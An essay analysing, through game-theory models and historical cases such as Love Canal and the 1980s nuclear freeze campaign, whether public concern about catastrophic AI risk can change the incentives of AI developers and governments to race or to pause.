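# Whether public belief in AI risk changes the incentives of developers and governments

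## How a belief about danger could change what racing is worth

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would share human goals, and if it did not, people might be unable to stop it. Some people worry more about misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons with an AI's help, or about war between states that fear each other's AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a newer worry, that companies have begun to pursue AI that designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn, and that nobody has a clear framework for predicting where this leads. Katja Grace, of the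 research group AI Impacts, wrote in Time in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, from high-level machine intelligence.

Companies and states still race because they expect large gains from being first. A race here is a competition in which each side gains by moving faster than its rival, even if that means giving up some safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American policy institute RAND, list what the first mover might win: new markets, influence over technical standards, diplomatic leverage and military advantage. They cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. Fear of coming second is another reason to race, since a company or government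 that slows down may only let a rival take these gains.

Many people who fear a catastrophe hope that wider concern will make developers and governments hold back, meaning develop AI more slowly, or not at all, to reduce risk. Concern can have this effect only if it changes someone's incentive, which is what that person or organisation expects to gain or lose by making one choice rather than another.

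### Belief, salience and common knowledge

Talk of "raising awareness" usually runs together believing in a risk, giving it weight, and knowing that others believe in it too.

Belief about AI risk can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a public talk and discussion at Harvard. The views of people who had known least about the subject changed most. Afterwards, 96% of the audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical of the public, and people can agree that something should be a global priority without giving anything up for it.

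Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote, buy, invest or choose a job. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that decides no votes, however many people hold it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draw a similar line between the width of a consensus, or how many people share it, and its depth, or how strongly they seem to feel. A wide but shallow consensus is easy to resist. Kuran and Sunstein point out that five people who insist that failing to recycle a can is a horrible crime may exert more pressure than fifty with mild concerns.

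Common knowledge is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents of an apartment building who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains, without knowing that the others have seen it too. In one of the paper's experiments, people watched videos of two security guards seeing a coffee spill. Participants accepted that the guards could be said to have endlessly layered mutual knowledge ("she knows that he knows that she knows") 89.5% of the time when the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, and 17.5% of the time when both watched from hiding. Earlier studies had found that people in a hunting game choose the joint hunt more often when a public smoke signal announces the quarry than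 when private messages do.

This matters for AI because a developer that will slow down only if its rival does needs to know that the rival is worried too. A public warning is of limited help, because everyone then knows that everyone heard it, but not that everyone believed it. The participants in these experiments also had no rival with a reason to fake concern.

### How concern grows and how it stays hidden

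Most people cannot check a claim about a technical danger, so they go by how easily examples come to mind (psychologists call this the availability heuristic) and by what others appear to think. Kuran and Sunstein describe an availability cascade as a process in which a collective belief reinforces itself through these two habits. For example, Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but defers to Ames. Cotton would have laughed at Ames alone but takes the two of them seriously, and Douglas joins without further thought. Some people go along because they think the others know something, and some because they fear disapproval if they dissent. Repetition, even by one person, can have some of the same effect as more people agreeing, because a statement heard many times is easier to recall and so seems less doubtful.

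The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that a local government had built around a chemical dump. Newspapers began reporting residents' fears after the canal overflowed in 1976. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door, led the homeowners' association and eventually appeared on national television. A state health commissioner spoke of a "great and imminent peril". The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families at state expense. By 1980, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years. Later peer-reviewed studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

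So concern can grow and lead to costly action whether or not the danger is real, and its growth is not evidence either way. Kuran and Sunstein add that a judgment based on little information can be easily changed, although Americans' fear of waste sites lasted. People have no past instance of human extinction by AI to recall, so if the theory is right, concern should grow slowly until a smaller event gives them something to picture.

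Concern can also exist for years without showing. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses the term preference falsification for conveying a preference other than the one a person holds. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as the one a person would express "in the absence of social pressures". In his model, people choose whether to side publicly with the government or the opposition. The rewards for joining each side grow with its apparent size, and people weigh them against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. People differ in how much discomfort they will bear. A minor event can lead a few to join the opposition, which then looks larger, and others find it worthwhile to follow. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The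 following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was privately telling associates that the Shah would survive.

Engineers or officials who fear AI might likewise keep quiet while they think no one else shares their fear, and then all speak up within weeks. The theory is easy to misuse because it can explain people's silence as well as their speaking up. It also applies in reverse, since people who doubt the danger have a reason to sound alarmed once alarm is the respectable view.

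### Two developers and a believed loss

Suppose two developers each choose to hold back or to race. Before any loss from a disaster, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and its rival 1. The chance of a disaster is 20% if only one races and 25% if both do, and each developer believes a disaster would cost it L. Each entry below is the expected payoff to the developer choosing the row.

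| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − 0.2L |
| Race | 5 − 0.2L | 2 − 0.25L |

When the rival holds back, racing is better if 5 − 0.2L is more than 3, which means L is below 10. When the rival races, racing is better if 2 − 0.25L is more than 1 − 0.2L, which means L is below 20. If L is below 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. If L is between 10 and 20, it is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), because each wants to do what the other does. If L is above 20, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

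| Believed L | Rival holds back: hold back / race | Rival races: hold back / race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0.75 |
| 12 | 3 / 2.6 | −1.4 / −1 |
| 30 | 3 / −1 | −5 / −5.5 |

In the middle range, the developers still have to trust each other, but they need less trust as their fear grows. At L = 12, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and at L = 15 that threshold falls to 20%.

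All of this assumes that both sides believe in the danger. If only one does, the other expects no disaster and races regardless. At L = 12 the worried developer races too, because its expected payoff is −1 if it races and −1.4 if it holds back. At L = 30 it holds back, which lowers the chance of disaster from 25% to 20% but gives its unworried rival the lead. Campaigners who persuade only one company or country may get either result.

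The threshold of 20 depends on how much danger the second racer adds, here five percentage points. If the second racer added none, holding back against a racing rival would never be the better choice, however large L was. Conitzer, a game theorist, considers both extremes. When the risks from two developers add up, a high enough risk makes abstaining best for each, whatever the other does. When one attempt is as dangerous as two, the result is an assurance game, which Conitzer compares to a duplex house that may be extremely flammable. Someone living there alone would never light a candle. But if a neighbour lights them anyway, one's own candles add no danger, so one might as well enjoy them. Conitzer thinks people could drift into this situation only by habit, after years of safely lighting small candles before the shops began to sell only large ones.

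Abraham and colleagues find the same dividing line between a dilemma and an assurance game. In their model, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all human mental work) gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A cautious country has a chance x, less than one half, of beating a hasty one. If either country is hasty, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (½ − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds comparable thresholds in a fuller two-country model.

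The economist David Tan disputes this reassuring conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Tan argues that once a race is under way, a disaster that would hit everyone appears in both sides' payoffs whichever side moves first. It therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a worse disaster only widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy at an expected loss. This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the rival will continue by default and that second place is worth almost nothing. Where both hold, frightening the competitors achieves little. Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues largely over whether developers are still choosing to enter a race or are already deep in one.

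### Grace's case against the arms-race picture

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that racing to build AI need not have the incentives of an arms race, in which whoever stops loses, though people who defend racing usually describe it that way. In Grace's version of a classic arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other, so building is always the better choice. If building also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both sides have, a lone builder expects to lose 1, while neither side loses anything if neither builds. Each side then does best by doing whatever the other does. If building is certain to destroy everything, neither side has a reason to build, whatever its rival plans.

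Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some safety work benefits the rival. In one run, an AI built without adequate safety had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent put all its effort into speed. The other side still did best by putting all its effort into safety, because half the benefit reached the opponent and made its likely victory less dangerous. Grace concedes that the models are probably not very good, but they show that the case for racing depends on numbers its advocates seldom state.

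Grace wrote in Time that "with AI, the winner may be advanced AI itself." She described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because Bob might, and Bob would be less careful. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates what people are doing from what is in their interest. Cities may be hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, but their hurry doesn't show whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, a disadvantage missing from a model in which both sides choose once, at the same time.

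The best argument for racing despite the danger appears in Grace's own 2022 essay, where she recounts an argument with friends. If there is even a small chance of survival, and the other side would use its victory worse, then who wins matters so much that racing may be worth a large risk. Grace answers that foreign winners would probably want much the same things in the end, and she may be right, but few governments plan on that assumption.

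If the racers have misjudged their own interest, better information could be enough to change what they do. Grace observes that people everywhere avoid eating sand without needing a treaty. But if racing really is in the racers' interest, persuading them of the danger will do little, and someone has to change their incentives.

### Routes from belief to incentive

Belief in AI risk could change the value of racing most directly through leaders' own estimates of the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have both publicly given figures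 of 10% or more. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why those two, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, could not simply arrange a pause. Their continued racing does not prove that their stated fears are insincere, because in an assurance game even a worried developer will race if it expects its rivals to race.

Voters can push a politician to act on a fear he does not share. The governor in the Love Canal affair was facing an election, and although some of his statements grew milder once scientists began to question the danger, he did not stop the relocations. This kind of pressure works only if the issue is prominent in voters' minds when an election is near.

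Customers and investors change what winning is worth. Suppose in the example that buyers shun a developer that raced alone, so that its payoff falls from 5 to less than the 3 it would get if both developers held back. If its rival holds back, its best reply is then to hold back too, even if it doesn't fear a disaster. Investors could have a similar effect by demanding a higher return from companies that race, though many of them invest because they expect someone to win.

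Staff matter because few people can do the work. Tan notes that several well-known safety researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere resigned in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Resignations like these raise a company's costs, but they may also leave it with a less worried workforce, so the net effect is unclear.

Courts and insurers can turn a shared loss into a private one. Tan's argument about cancellation does not apply to a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafely. In the two-developer example, an expected penalty of just over 2 on anyone who races makes holding back best in every case, even if neither developer fears disaster. A shared disaster had the same effect only if a single racer created an expected loss of 4. No court would be left to impose a penalty after an extinction, but Tan answers that the same technical failure could cause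 a smaller accident, and that a developer unable to tell in advance which it will be has reason to fear a lawsuit. Public belief affects liability through the legislators who write the rules and the judges and juries who apply them. After Love Canal, the chemical company's parent settled with residents for $20 million, New York for $98 million and the federal government for $129 million.

Lastly, a belief about danger can change what each side expects its rivals to do. Those expectations decide the outcome in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the others will too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared fear will lead to cooperation only if the two countries can establish common knowledge of it and check each other's compliance. *Coordination by common knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if everyone thinks AGI is inevitable, nobody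 has a reason to wait, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling.

### When fear makes racing more attractive

Evidence that AI could overpower humanity is also evidence that AI is powerful. Suppose a warning raises a developer's believed L from 8 to 15, enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game, but also convinces it that a lone winner would get 7 instead of 5. Racing alone is now worth 7 − 3 = 4, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Governments seem especially susceptible to this effect, because they would hate for a rival alone to have a weapon frightening enough to ban. Individuals can be susceptible too. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see the choice as between dying and living more or less forever.

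Worried people may also join the race because they believe they would be more careful than their rivals, as several founders of AI companies did. In the example, a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 25%. Its entry therefore makes people safer only if its own care or its influence on others lowers the risk by more than those five points.

### Three questions for each case

A belief about danger can make racing more or less attractive. A case in which people grew afraid and development of a technology then slowed therefore proves little until we know whether belief changed, whether anyone then made a sacrifice, and whether they would have made it anyway.

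To tell whether public belief has changed, researchers need to measure it before and after, preferably in a way that shows whether people also care more or only agree more. An act counts as a sacrifice if it gives up money, votes, time or a lead over a rival. Signing a statement seldom counts, and neither does promising to stop if everyone else does, unless someone prepares to keep the promise.

The hardest question to settle is what would have happened without the change in belief, because companies drop products that would have failed anyway and politicians pass laws that they already wanted. In the Love Canal case, belief changed and the spending was real, but the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978. Kuran and Sunstein still judge that the publicity was crucial to the law's passage in 1980, which is plausible.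 But since the drafting had already begun, the alarm cannot have caused the whole law, and perhaps affected only its date and its size.

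## A model of two countries deciding whether to race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues use a formal model to calculate how afraid a government would have to be before holding back served its own interest. The model cannot show that fear made any government give something up. Roussel and his colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could suit two rival powers even if each cares only about itself. Two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. The conclusion supports the institute's position, but the equations are in an appendix and anyone can rerun them.

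### The ingredients

Each country chooses once whether to race or pause, and the game ends when one of them builds superintelligence. A country that wins safely gets 1. A country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W = 1 and as much as the winner if W = 0. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −C.

C is the number that public concern would have to change. At W = 1, a country that loses everything to its rival gets a payoff of zero, so C = 2 means that the drop from subjugation to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from victory to subjugation. Someone who thinks rule by the rival is nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to 0, however much they dread extinction.

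The safety level, s, is the chance that a winner keeps control. A country that pauses has s = 1. For a country that races, Roussel and colleagues set s = 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base this on expert surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, but many researchers see a larger chance of other lasting disasters.

Each country's chance of winning depends on its lead and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both countries make the same choice, a country with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A lead of 0.2 gives an 88% chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 73% chance when σ is 0.2. A country that races while its rival pauses adds 1 − s to its lead. If the two countries start level and σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

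The word "pause" is a little misleading here, because when both countries pause in this model, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence. They are choosing to build it more slowly and with perfect care, and the model has no payoff for the world staying as it is. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one country always wins, so σ can only measure how much luck decides which one, although they also describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

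### Payoffs and thresholds

A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
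| 12 | 0.50 | −0.78 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

As C rises, the game changes in the same way as in the earlier example of two developers. It is a prisoner's dilemma at C = 1 and an assurance game at C = 4, and at C = 12 pausing is always the better choice.

To find where the game changes, set the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing. Write q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ. If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

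C ≥ Wq(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sWq(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Between equals q is ½ and B is 1.5, so the thresholds come out at about 1.6 and 8.9.

The second threshold is so much higher because a lone pause achieves very little. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other still wins 82% of the time, with a 15% risk of catastrophe when it does, so the overall chance is 12.3%. Pausing alone therefore cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 percentage points. As σ shrinks towards zero, a lone pauser almost never wins and barely reduces the risk, so the second threshold grows without limit. Tan's argument that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision is close to this extreme case, in which holding back leaves the decision to the rival.

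Between the two thresholds, a country again needs less trust in its rival to justify pausing as its fear grows. At C = 2, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79% likely to pause. That minimum falls to 31% at C = 4 and 3% at C = 8.

A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. With W = 0.7, so that a safe loser still gets 0.3, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. W depends partly on what the loser expects the winner to do with its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which a state on its way to a decisive advantage knows whether it would violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not. If such a state could prove its good intentions, its rival would have less to fear from losing, and a pause would require less fear of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that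 this makes the race more dangerous, partly because it raises the risk of a war between great powers. The model of Roussel and colleagues leaves that danger out, because a bigger W only makes racing more attractive in it.

A larger role for luck also helps, because a country that cuts corners can no longer count on winning as a result. At σ = 0.2, the thresholds for two equally matched countries are about 0.8 and 2.2.

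*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to enforce agreements, includes a smaller calculation in which an agreement's stability comes almost entirely from doubt about winning. If victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and the chance of doom is at least 10%, an agreement is stable unless one side thinks it has a better than 74% chance of winning by breaking it (1/(0.9 × 1.5)). With no chance of doom, the threshold is 67%. Fear of doom raises the threshold so little because the calculation gives doom the same value as losing the race, which amounts to setting C at zero.

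### When one country is ahead

A lead gives the two countries different incentives. If W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, and one country has a lead of 0.2, racing against a pausing laggard would raise the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 97% but carry a 15% risk of ruin, so the leader would rather pause even at C = 0. Racing against a pausing leader would raise the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%, so the laggard would race unless C is above about 3.6.

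Roussel and colleagues give names to the four situations that can arise.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Equal countries | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not arise | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

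In "Subversion", the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, because its lead still gives it a 62% chance of winning, and its win would be safe.

A lead raises, from 1.6 to 3.6, the level of fear (C) at which a mutual pause first becomes possible. But once C reaches 3.6, the countries no longer have to trust each other, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. The situation in which a pause depends on trust disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.13.

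In either version, the country that is behind determines whether a mutual pause is possible. If the United States is ahead of China, American fear can at most lead the United States to pause, and a joint pause depends on how worried the Chinese government is.

### Worse, or more likely?

People who become more afraid of AI may come to think that losing control would be worse, which raises C in the model, or that it is more likely, which lowers s. These two changes have different effects.

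Suppose racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 15% (s = 0.7). For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold for joining a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21. Believing that racing is riskier therefore makes a country more willing to join a mutual pause but less willing to pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues use one number, 1 − s, for both the safety a racer gives up and the speed it gains. A racer with s = 0.7 is therefore twice as dangerous as one with s = 0.85 and gets twice the head start. That head start leaves a country that pauses alone with a 5% chance of winning, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 28.6%.

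That makes sense if people have learned that racers are taking more shortcuts. But most warnings about AI are that the shortcuts companies already take are more dangerous than they look, and learning this doesn't make anyone faster. The table below gives both thresholds under each reading. In the last column, the speed gained by racing stays at 0.15 whatever the risk.

| Risk from racing | Speed gained rises with the risk: pause if rival pauses / pause regardless | Speed gained stays fixed: pause if rival pauses / pause regardless |
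|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 / 5.2 | 6.8 / 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 / 8.9 | 1.6 / 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 / 21 | 0.3 / 3.1 |

With the speed fixed, a higher perceived risk helps both kinds of pause a great deal. The published equations therefore probably understate how much a change in belief about the likelihood of disaster could matter, which is odd because the paper was written to show that rising concern makes a moratorium more plausible.

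### From rising concern to a moratorium

The paper's weakest step is its move from objective to perceived cost, which comes after the mathematics. Roussel and colleagues define C as an objective cost, the same for both countries. They then observe, correctly, that governments act on what they perceive, and argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing the open letters of 2023, American polls, and the safety summit and institutes that followed. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume, though they accept that competition still dominates. They also concede that the model leaves out differing beliefs.

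Most of this evidence is about how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might cause human extinction has not said how bad extinction would be compared with Chinese or American supremacy, which is what C measures. Nobody has measured C for any government, so a claim that C is rising could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.5, which would change nothing, or from 1 to 4, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma between equally matched countries into an assurance game.

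The omission of differing beliefs matters more, because a worried country facing an unworried one is in the same position as the lone worried developer in the earlier example. Suppose two equal countries have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the rival's C is 1. A campaign that raised the other country's C from 1 to 8 would be extremely successful, but both countries would still race because 8 is below the higher threshold. If the rival's C were 2, the same campaign could lead both countries to pause, provided the rival knew about the change and believed it.

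Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reach a milder conclusion because their states can choose any level of safety instead of simply racing or pausing. In their model, the expected safety of a race rises or stays the same as states' average aversion to a disaster increases. They assume that democracies are more averse to a disaster than autocracies are, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because its rival cuts corners. Concern in one country would still improve safety in this model, but less than the same concern in both.

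Another difference in belief can make fear a reason to race. Roussel and colleagues give both racers the same s, whereas Tan lets each country believe it is the more careful one. If a country expects its own system to be safe with probability a and its rival's with probability b, deploying first gives it an extra benefit of D(a − b), where D is the harm from a catastrophe. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With a at 80% and b at 60%, the premium is 2 when D is 10, and 10 when D is 50. The more such a country fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy first. Both countries can have this incentive at once, because each can believe it is more careful than the other.

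Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as one rational actor, which they admit is a simplification. A government's interests can differ from its public's. An American administration has an election to win within four years, and may follow its short-term interest even where a pause would serve the country better. The polls are of limited use here because they measure whether people believe in the risk, not how much importance they give it.

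### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Rivals who want to prove that they are holding back may have to open their laboratories or publish their test results, which also reveals how far they have got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, found that knowing rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each team draws a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, e, corresponds to W, so a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to a team. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose under three levels of information.

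If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own skill, more skilled teams choose higher safety levels. If every team knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level is the gap in skill between the top two teams divided by e, so the leader takes more risk when the second team is close behind.

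In the model, two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 2 have a 0% chance of disaster when neither knows either team's skill, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when all skills are public. Ignorance is always the safest of the three, but which of the other two is safer depends on enmity and µ. When both are 0.5, the chances are 50%, 78% and 67% respectively, so making all skills public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

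In real research, the best team is rarely certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model through a number m, called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small advantage wins. In their simulations with strong enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when it is below. When luck matters more, a leader with a close rival gains less by cutting corners. Public knowledge also lets a competitor too far behind to win see that it may as well stop.

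They use the same formula for winning as Roussel and colleagues, with m in place of 1/σ. The values of σ above, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to m = 10 and m = 5, which fall on opposite sides of the crossover. Whether rivals should publish their progress may therefore depend on a quantity nobody can measure, and the crossover would move with different assumptions about enmity and skill.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The Americans built quickly, and by the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Openness would have helped in that case. It had the opposite effect when the Soviets launched Sputnik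 in October 1957. The launch publicly showed that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had let the American satellite programme drift, made it a priority. Both examples were picked to fit a theory and don't test it, but they show that a government's beliefs about its rival can drive a race even when those beliefs are wrong.

Hidden capabilities are a problem, however, for agreements that depend on each side seeing that the other has kept its word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that share a risk of disaster. In the model, a low risk sustains endless racing and a high risk rules it out, but slowing down is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams cannot bargain and so use information only to decide when to gamble.

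None of these results covers what happens when a government knows how much its rival fears AI. Two governments would do better to learn that they are equally afraid than to learn who is ahead, and in principle they could learn the first without the second. But a government can easily fake a statement of fear, and an inspection to verify it would also reveal the government's capability.

Warnings can also change what governments believe about the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the risk by persuading states that a small lead will be decisive. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a government with C = 5 in an even race would pause at σ = 0.2 whatever its rival did. If it became convinced that the route to superintelligence was clear, so that σ fell to 0.1, it would pause only if it trusted the rival to do the same. Campaigners who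 argue that superintelligence is both close and deadly may therefore give governments reasons both to pause and to race.

### Races and pauses that last

A single choice made once is a poor picture of a competition that goes on for years. Abraham and colleagues, whose one-shot model appeared earlier, also let the two countries choose again and again until one of them builds AGI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and T the net gain from racing alone in the one-shot game. If both countries stick to whatever they first choose, mutual caution is stable when

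T(1 − p)/p < g − h

where g is what a country earns per round while both are careful, and h is what it earns by racing alone. With T = 1 and p = 0.9, caution has to earn only 0.11 more per round. With p = 0.5 it has to earn 1 more. Believing that AGI is imminent makes restraint harder, because there is less time in which its steady rewards can outweigh the final prize.

Caution may not earn more per round, since faster companies usually have better products to sell. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to race permanently once the other does. If AGI is far enough off, it is then enough that both earn more in the meantime by being careful than by racing. Abraham and colleagues mention that public alarm could help if a minor accident set off a backlash that stalled development and shrank the advantage of moving first, but they do not include this in the model.

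*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with sabotage among their options. In the one-shot version, both countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan asks how long an agreement between two countries to pause could last. Each side can cheat in secret, and each pays for monitoring to catch the other in time to respond. An agreement is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the pause. Part of that gain is a lower risk of catastrophe, so the more a country fears catastrophe, the more it is willing to spend on monitoring.

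Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan took many of the inputs from a scenario and invented others, so the dates mean little. The trend is more believable, and it suggests that a government's fear would have to grow during a pause, or monitoring would have to get cheaper, for the agreement to last. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome throughout.

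Companies within each country also race each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three developers who know that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. They race anyway and finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would take 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The model doesn't prove that frightened companies will race, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that they would. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk, and the rest arises because each developer ignores the share of the danger that falls on the others. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for 44% of the extra risk. Persuading developers to count the harm to their rivals would therefore remove part of the problem but leave the prize in place. One developer slowing down alone would achieve much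 less than a rule binding all three, because in Gan's calculations its rivals slow only part of the way.

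## The nuclear freeze movement and arms control in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans and Europeans campaigned against nuclear weapons because they feared a war that might kill most of them. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, the first time they had given up a whole class of nuclear weapon. The case resembles the models of an AI race in that it involved two rival powers, a disaster that would have hit both, and a public that became alarmed during the race. But historians still disagree about whether the alarm did much to bring about the treaty.

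### A popular idea becomes a campaign

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began aiming a new missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to respond by deploying 572 American missiles from late 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, raised military spending, and some of his officials talked as though a nuclear war would be easy to survive. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) quotes a defence official who recommended hiding in ditches covered with doors and earth, and thought everyone would live if there were "enough shovels to go around".

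The evidence on how frightened people were is mixed. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. But the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and concluded that the average person thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years and seldom worried about it. Respondents in a Pittsburgh sample estimated a one-in-three chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes.

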